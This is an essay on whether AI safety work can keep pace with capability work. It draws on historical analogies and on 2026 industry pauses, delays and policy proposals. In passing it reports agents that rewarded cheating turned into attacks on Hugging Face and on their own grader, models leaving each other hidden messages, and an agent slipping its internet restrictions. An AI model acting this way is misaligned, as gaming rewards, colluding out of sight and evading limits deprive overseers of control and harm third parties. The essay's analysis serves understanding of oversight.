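In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), judges preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred the new model 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had examples to copy. They even preferred a version of the new model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which came out that November.

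This supports the claim that safety is part of making a system work, but it also weakens the claim about hardened designs, because at least one important safety improvement took little computing power to add late. OpenAI finished GPT-3 in 2020 and added feedback training afterwards, using only about 2 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the original model.

A commercial company that wanted a useful chatbot would probably have found a method like this even without alignment researchers. But customers demand fixes only for faults they notice, so developers may still need encouragement to do other safety work. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The people giving feedback rewarded what looked right, as did the ChatGPT users who gave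 a thumbs-up to flattery.

Everyone can see when a bridge falls down. An AI system with a hidden fault may look as if it works, and its users may like it. The bridge comparison therefore works for faults that annoy paying customers, but not for faults that are rare, hidden or mainly harmful to other people. A catastrophe would most likely come from those, so developers need a reason to look for them besides sales. (Critics add that safety work which improves the product also speeds up the race to build advanced AI.)

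### A failure that nobody can repair

Bridge builders have learned from collapses, and aircraft engineers learned from the Comet crashes. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, nobody would be in a position to learn from that failure.

People disagree about this premise more than about the other three. MIRI expects loss of control to lead to human extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Sridhar and her co-authors, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says there are "multiple natural checkpoints" at which researchers can reduce the risk. Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe through gradual refinement, as jet engines did. No one has yet observed an irreversible AI failure.

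The premise matters even if it is uncertain. Suppose a technology has 20 serious faults, engineers discover each one through an accident, and each accident has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one accident will be irreversible is then about 18 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million per accident has little reason to worry about letting engineers learn in the usual way.

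Some smaller mistakes are clearly irreversible. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download and then finds that it helps criminals make a poison, the company can't recall the copies. The risk of even a mistake this size is a good reason to test before release.

This premise also makes it harder to defend working on safety and capability in parallel. If some failures appear only in real systems, and the worst of them can't be undone, researchers have to learn from weaker systems that fail in the same way but do less damage. Parallel work therefore depends on each generation of AI failing in ways that help researchers predict how the next will fail. If advanced AI fails in entirely new ways, years of work on weaker systems could leave people with false confidence, and stopping development would look better.

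Researchers had useful early warning of at least one problem. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles instead of finishing the race, crashing and catching fire, because it scored more points by hitting the same targets repeatedly. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after training that had rewarded undetected cheating. This was the same kind of fault, so the researchers who worried about it in 2016 were working on the right problem, though OpenAI still didn't prevent it despite ten years' notice.

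### Biologists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

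In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It loosened the rules over the following years as experiments continued without the feared harm. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria, and no known epidemic has come from the technique.

Of the three historical examples, this one best supports working on safety and capability in parallel. The biologists paused for about seven months, resumed before they had solved every problem, and changed the rules as they learned more. But as with the millennium bug, we can't tell whether the precautions prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

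AI developers would find it harder to do the same. In 1975 a fairly small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and a biologist who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival. The leading AI companies pay for their own research and have billions of dollars at stake. AI agents can also be harder to contain than bacteria because they can look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of their test.

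### Reactors and their accidents

Nuclear engineers worked on safety from the beginning. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, one man stood by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop an emergency control rod. The best-known accidents came decades later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

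Early safety work is of little use if nobody acts on the findings. In two of these cases, somebody already knew about the weakness. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had shown Soviet specialists some of the flaws in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. The company that ran the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but it hadn't raised the plant's defences when a wave of about that height hit three years later.

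Russell argues that the accidents kept the nuclear industry from doing much of the good it could have done. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and by 2019 Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland had announced plans to do so. He concludes that an industry can't deliver its benefits unless it deals with its risks.

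The accidents surely did some of this damage, but his figures exaggerate it. Reactors take years to build, so many of those that opened just before Chernobyl were ordered in the early 1970s. American companies had almost stopped ordering new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, because projects were running far over budget and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public fear also did harm, since countries that burned coal instead of using nuclear power had more deaths from air pollution.

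After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, engineers changed the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of the same type, and several ran for decades afterwards. That example of late repairs doesn't help much with AI, because engineers don't understand a fault in a model nearly as well as physicists understand a chain reaction. Anyone with the files can also copy an AI model in minutes, whereas a reactor stays where it was built and in most countries needs a license before it can run.

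As with nuclear power, one AI company's carelessness can ruin the prospects of careful companies elsewhere. Germany, for example, decided to close its reactors because of an accident in Japan. A company that pays for only part of the harm its accidents cause will spend too little on preventing them, unless a government makes it spend more.

### An internet without locks

The engineers who designed the internet mostly put security off. They wanted any computer to be able to reach any other, and the early users were researchers who largely trusted one another. The network adopted its basic rules for exchanging data on 1 January 1983. The email standard of the time let senders put any name on a message, a weakness that forgers still exploit.

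In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread to about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. In February 2008 Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country but made it unreachable in much of the world for about two hours, because networks generally accepted routing information from other networks without verifying it.

Repairs have been slow and uneven. Engineers published a way to verify internet addresses with digital signatures in 1997, but the signatures reached the top level of the address system only in 2010, and most ".com" addresses still don't use them. Web page encryption, which Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s, now protects nearly all web traffic, partly because browsers began to warn people about unprotected sites and a non-profit gave away the certificates that sites need.

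So a retrofit can succeed, but this one took more than twenty years. Starting with strict security might also have been worse, since part of the internet's appeal was that anyone could connect to it cheaply. Billions of people use it every day despite its faults, and a sceptic could fairly say that society will cope with AI's faults in the same way.

AI is easier to repair than the internet in one respect, because an AI company can correct its own model without asking anyone. A new internet standard doesn't do any good until both ends of a connection adopt it, so nobody gains much by going first. But an AI company can't correct copies of its model that people have already downloaded, and people could repair the internet only because its failures left them in control of it.

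### The culture of safety

Steven Pinker finds this kind of history reassuring. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he recalls that Western societies a century ago put up with shocking numbers of deaths from accidents in factories, in homes and on the roads. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to improve rules and designs, and these death rates have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. He expects people to develop AI in the same way, in small steps, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it afterwards. He finds it absurd that anyone clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it.

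Pinker also thinks alarm does harm. For example, fear of suitcase nuclear bombs helped push governments into collecting phone records, which he thinks did little for security.

Russell notes that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He also replies that this culture consists of people pointing out dangers, which fits the history of road safety. American cars became safer partly because critics protested, above all Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the carmakers. Congress passed a vehicle safety law the next year. Pinker can still reasonably ask people who warn about AI to be as specific as Nader was.

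A more serious weakness is that Pinker's account depends on accident statistics, which are no help against an accident that could happen only once. He also assumes that systems can be tested safely before they are used, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

Industries that must keep accidents rare study near misses instead. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which publishes many of the reports with the names removed so that other pilots can learn from them. AI has the beginnings of a similar system. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Engineers at one AI company will learn much less from another's near miss if they see only a summary.

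## Whether working in parallel is enough

Safety work done alongside capability work protects people only if it keeps up. If a company's models improve faster than its ability to check them, it must either slow its capability work or accept a gap that widens with every model. Some people think nobody should slow down, others think slowing down is far too little, and in 2026 the leading AI companies tried something in between.

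### How fast to go

Marc Andreessen, an American investor whose firm backs AI companies, wants developers to build AI as fast as they can. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that AI is code that people control, that it has no wish to kill anyone, and that existing laws already cover most crimes people could commit with it. He thinks governments should use AI to defend against misuse. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from the same year, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

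That may well be true, and people who want to slow down should admit it. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 30 million more deaths. But 30 million is less than 0.4 per cent of everyone alive, so the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on his belief that the risk is close to zero.

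President Trump's administration also favours speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the president's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration's July 2025 AI plan also called for research into how AI systems work internally and how people can control them. The administration supports some safety work but doesn't want it to determine how fast AI is developed.

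In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that governments should speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them. He assumed that people will eventually build most of what is possible, so governments have more influence over the order of inventions than over which ones are eventually made. One of his examples in *Superintelligence* is nanotechnology, which builds things from individual molecules. If it comes first, people have to survive its dangers and later those of superintelligence, whereas a safe superintelligence built first can help with the dangers of nanotechnology.

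This is a harder standard for safety work than the parallel position, because the protection should arrive before the danger. It is also hard to apply within AI, where the same method can make a model both safer and easier to sell, and someone still has to slow the dangerous technology down.

Bostrom has since made a case for developing AI quickly at first. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, he considered only the interests of people now alive, all of whom will eventually die if nobody builds it. Under many assumptions, he found that they should accept even a high risk of catastrophe, move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends on leaving out future generations and on AI making lives much longer and better.

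Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow a model's goals through training and can't tell what those goals are. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't physically repair after launch. They want a treaty that would require international monitoring of any group of advanced chips above a set limit, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke its rules.

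In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, which more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". If some failures appear only in real systems, scientists may never reach that consensus before superintelligence is built, in which case the ban would last indefinitely. Many of the signatories would presumably accept an indefinite ban.

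In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards. The bill would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could keep improving their models in existing data centres.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a version of the parallel position that he calls pacing, in which companies would go on training models, but slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight".

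Researchers probably do learn more from current models. But they would learn still more from the next one, so the same argument could always justify building another. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that studying even the last safe model can't reveal how the first dangerous one will behave. Pacing development also works only if someone can recognise when to stop.

### Counting the safety work

Estimates of how much safety work exists depend on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used a broad definition to search the research literature. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy looked only at papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the field, estimated how many people work on safety full time.

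| What they counted | Result | What they meant by safety |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 2017–2022 (Emerging Technology Observatory) | About 30,000, or 2% of AI research | Includes work on making any AI system reliable or easier to understand |
| Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | 80 | Only technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse |
| Staff, 2025 (McAleese) | About 600 technical and 500 other | Mostly organisations concerned with catastrophic risk |

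A paper that helps a hospital's image classifier handle blurred scans could count in the first row but not in the second. Companies also don't publish some of their safety work, so 80 papers is a minimum.

Spending is harder to count because companies don't publish comparable budgets. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Dustin Moskovitz's network reportedly planned to spend $1 billion or more in 2026, but that sum also covers policy and advocacy. Comparing such sums with the roughly $400 billion that four technology companies spent on data centres and other equipment in 2025, as people sometimes do, exaggerates the imbalance, since much of the equipment serves customers rather than capability research. Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Science* in 2024 that companies and public funders should devote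 at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Nobody has published figures suggesting that any leading company comes close to that share.

All of these figures measure effort, but how many researchers are enough depends on how hard the problem is. A more useful measure is how quickly people notice when a model does something it shouldn't. By that measure, safety work was falling behind in 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to leave each other messages for months during training, and that the company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has also found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

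### Promises about pace

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date". The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near the promised 20 per cent.

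Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been worth less than it sounded, because the company promised 20 per cent of the computing power it already had, not of what it would buy later. If its computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be about a quarter of one per cent of the total after four years.

Anthropic made a different kind of promise in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. If a model became capable enough to need precautions that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause training until it had them. This promise makes parallel work a rule, because capability work has to wait whenever safety work falls behind.

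Anthropic dropped that part in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company would publish safety goals and regular risk reports instead. It reasoned that stopping alone would leave the most advanced AI to less careful developers. OpenAI's policy has had a similar clause since April 2025, which lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

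These clauses make the promises weakest in a close race, when people would most want companies to keep them. But a promise that a company is certain to break is worthless, and Anthropic at least announced the change before it had a model that would have made it either keep the promise or break it.

### From July to September 2026

In the July attack, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to get into the system that graded their performance. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei concedes that the damage was small, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He wants every company to act as though the attack had been its own failure. The companies have some reason to do so, because KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces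 delay in training company's latest AI model* lists smaller break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta during tests.

About a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking companies and governments to prepare to slow down if necessary, not to slow down immediately. A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 names on 28 July, including 267 anonymous signatories. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the number soon reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The public list was useful to people who had assumed that their calm colleagues weren't worried.

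OpenAI paused some of its training around that time. In August it announced a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

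Amodei's September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back from the public would not prevent a system from escaping during a test.

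On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It was still a change for an administration that had treated safety rules as an obstacle, though Trump continued to refuse to slow development.

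The evaluators' independence is also limited. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, and that Anthropic compares them to the government examiners who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic can make its examiners leave. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff are close friends with employees of AI companies.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

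Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If they all do safety work as McAleese defines it, their number is at least a sixth of his worldwide count of technical safety staff in 2025.

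Anthropic also began an experiment. After training a model more advanced than all previous ones, it will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait gives people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one, and so limits how fast AI can speed up its own development.

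Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, and his group has built a mathematical model of AI progress. The model gives these median delays if companies keep to a waiting period throughout the years of rapid progress.

| Waiting period after each advance | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
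|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay and can use the improvements once training starts. The waiting period, by contrast, affects every new model and slows the research itself.

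Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. They also depend on AI contributing a lot to research, and judging by OpenAI's figures from November, its contribution is still modest. If so, keeping new models out of research for two weeks would cause less delay than he estimates, and the six-week delay would matter more by comparison.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say these limits serve the same goal as building AI, which is to give people more power over their lives. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it has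 enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

Engineers call such a demonstration a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce one. But nobody can yet calculate how likely a model is to deceive its developers, the way a nuclear engineer can calculate how long a pump will last. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable with the present science. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure.

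OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *n* pieces, and the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity is better. It is easy to measure and follows general ability fairly well, but companies can compare their results only if they use the same text and adjust for how each model splits the text into pieces. Perplexity also misses much of what happens after pretraining. Training on human feedback made GPT-3 far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within a limit based on perplexity while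 its agents became more dangerous. OpenAI would use other tests as well.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Four readings of the same year

People who want fast development see these measures as a threat to competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company. He argues that the regulator is the weak point in Amodei's plan, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also fears that the largest companies will write the rules and shut out smaller ones. His first point deserves an answer, since officials with power over AI could misuse it. Amodei's proposals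 include a defined administrative process for blocking a model, meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but how good that process is would depend on the law.

Other critics doubt that the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know, since no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed the training by more than a month, and its commercial models came out on schedule. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The statement to investors is a reason to believe the delay happened, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, but it doesn't show that the delay was costly.

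People who want a halt think the delay is real but too small. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Amodei has to believe that careful management will make the risk acceptable, because nothing else could justify building the technology.

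Amodei sees the year as a reason to slow down but not to stop. He thinks a halt is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The events support parts of all four readings. The companies found serious faults in real systems and paused to work on them, as supporters of the parallel position recommend. But OpenAI's main pauses followed failures that its safety work had not prevented, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. A pause of a few weeks is also weak evidence about whether a company would stop for two years if it had to.

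### Does safety work speed up AI?

Some people object that safety research makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer. Their best example is training on human feedback, which helped turn GPT-3 into a product. Amodei's company, Anthropic, tries to start what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. This works best when Anthropic is ahead, but Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place could still set a good example.

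Safety work does more good than harm if it shortens the time needed to prepare protections by more than it shortens the time left before advanced AI arrives. For example, a method that brings advanced AI one month closer but makes the protection ready six months sooner gives people a net gain of five months. Nobody can measure either effect well, but researchers can often guess which is larger. Protecting a model from thieves or logging what agents do hardly makes a model more capable, but training it to carry out long tasks without supervision does, even if the developer's aim was to make it more reliable.

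Anthropic's waiting period relies on this distinction. It exempts safety, alignment and security research, so staff can use a new model for that work straight away. The company decides which projects qualify, and a team under pressure to move faster might describe borderline work as safety work. Outside evaluators could check a sample of the exempt projects.

### When a better model looks like a safer one

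In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether developers could pass off ordinary progress as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". For *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, they collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using the weighted average that varied most between models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' scores on each safety test and their capability scores.

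Many safety tests mostly measured capability. Tests of whether models repeat common falsehoods, of moral judgement and of how well chatbots follow requests all had correlations of about 0.8 with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. One measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.2, so improving it takes separate work. On a test of dangerous knowledge, safety scores fell as capability rose, with a correlation close to −0.9, because more capable models know more about weapons as well as everything else.

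Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that don't improve with capability. This is good advice about where to put effort, since the industry will pay for the rest anyway. But a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, even if the improvement came from greater capability. The correlations between safety tests and capability were also measured on models from 2024, and they may not hold for agents that can recognise a test.

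OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to monitor, which is a more recent example of a safety property that gets worse with capability. Measuring how easily models can be monitored would be a better way to judge progress than a test that every larger model passes. A developer could also compare two models with the same capability score and show that one is safer, since the difference would have to come from something other than general ability.

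### If only some slow down

The most common objection to slowing down is that a company that does so will fall behind its competitors. In the November essay, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complained in a statement that it had paused "at a real competitive cost". Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the company's proposal for shared standards, which would let progress continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage".

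Whether competition forces companies to race depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose two companies each value coming first at 10, coming second at 4 and a catastrophe at −100. If they go at the same speed, they have equal chances of coming first. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if both slow down, 5 per cent if only one does and 10 per cent if both race. The table shows the average result for one company, first with these risks and then with risks one-tenth as large.

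| This company's choice | Higher risk, rival slows | Higher risk, rival races | Lower risk, rival slows | Lower risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 5.9 | −1.2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Races | 4.5 | −3.7 | 9.5 | 5.9 |

Whatever its rival does, the company does better to slow down with the higher risks and to race with the lower ones, although even then both would be better off if both slowed down. So people who dismiss the danger help create the race that others cite as a reason not to slow down. A company that ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders will also count the loss as less than 100, and may race even if it accepts the higher risk figures.

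A law can change this by making every company slow down at once. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Until there is a law, he wants companies to set voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants states to remain free to go further than Congress, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

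American law can't bind Chinese companies. Amodei hopes to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips, and to use part of the American lead to work on safety. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Without Chinese cooperation, taking that extra time would use up the whole lead, unless the chip restrictions slowed China much more than they have so far. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that an international agreement is probably essential.

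Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States should want to race. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A race could also start a war, because a government that feared falling permanently behind might attack while it still could. Both countries could also lose control of the AI, and then finishing first would be no advantage. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that American efforts to win could provoke it to try.

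That assessment could be wrong, and China has little reason to announce such a plan. Chinese state media also distrusted Amodei's September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This suspicion is not surprising, since Amodei's essay also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. American officials will find it hard to persuade China that a slowdown is for everyone's safety while they use it to protect America's lead.

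In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Any agreement to slow down would require them to tell each other about failures, and the channel would give them some practice at that, though it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.
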